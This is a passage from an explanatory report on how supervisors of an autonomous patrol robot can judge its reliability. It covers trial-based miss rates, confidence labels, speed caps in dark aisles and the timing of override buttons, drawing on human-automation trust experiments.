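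Patrol supervisors rarely get such prompt feedback, since nobody may ever notice a fall or a fire that the robot missed. The facility would have to create its own record, for instance by laying a dummy on the floor of different aisles. If the robot detected the dummy in all 30 trials, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%. The trials must also include dark aisles, because 30 successes in good light would be weak evidence of how the robot performs in the dark. Supervisors may also give too much weight to early failures. Wang and colleagues cite research by Desai and colleagues in which early drops in reliability reduced trust more than later ones.

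Stated uncertainty helps only if it separates right decisions from wrong ones. In the scouting experiment, the robot's confidence fell when its working sensors contradicted the faulty camera. In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment, the program was right 90% of the time when it was "highly" confident and 60% when it was "somewhat" confident. Students who saw these labels did no better overall. They rejected more of the wrong advice at low confidence than at high confidence (74% against 64%), but also more of the right advice.

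In an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, a system that advised pilots about ice on their aircraft showed a larger difference in accuracy between confidence levels. It was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% when it was low, and the confidence display made pilots less likely to accept wrong advice. Some pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, which would have been the right choice three times in four. For the students, rejecting all low-confidence advice would have been wrong 60% of the time. The rail robot's makers would have to measure how often its decisions were wrong at each confidence level before adding a confidence label.

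A speed limit does not depend on the supervisor's judgement during the patrol. If the facility capped the speed at 0.6 m/s in dark aisles, the robot would take 33 seconds to pass the 20-metre row instead of 18. The limit would work even if the supervisor was watching another screen or trusted the robot too much. The facility would lose 15 seconds per row and any benefit the learned controller might have brought there. It would also still have to check that detection works in the dark at the lower speed.

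An override is useful only if it comes in time. The students in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment needed about 11 seconds to make a correct choice, even with the fuller display. A supervisor who took as long over the dim row would press the button after the robot had covered 12 of its 20 metres. Slowing the robot then would correct its speed for only the last eight metres. A single button that sends the robot back to the start of the row to repeat it at 0.6 m/s would let the supervisor correct the whole mistake, even after taking time to read the explanation.
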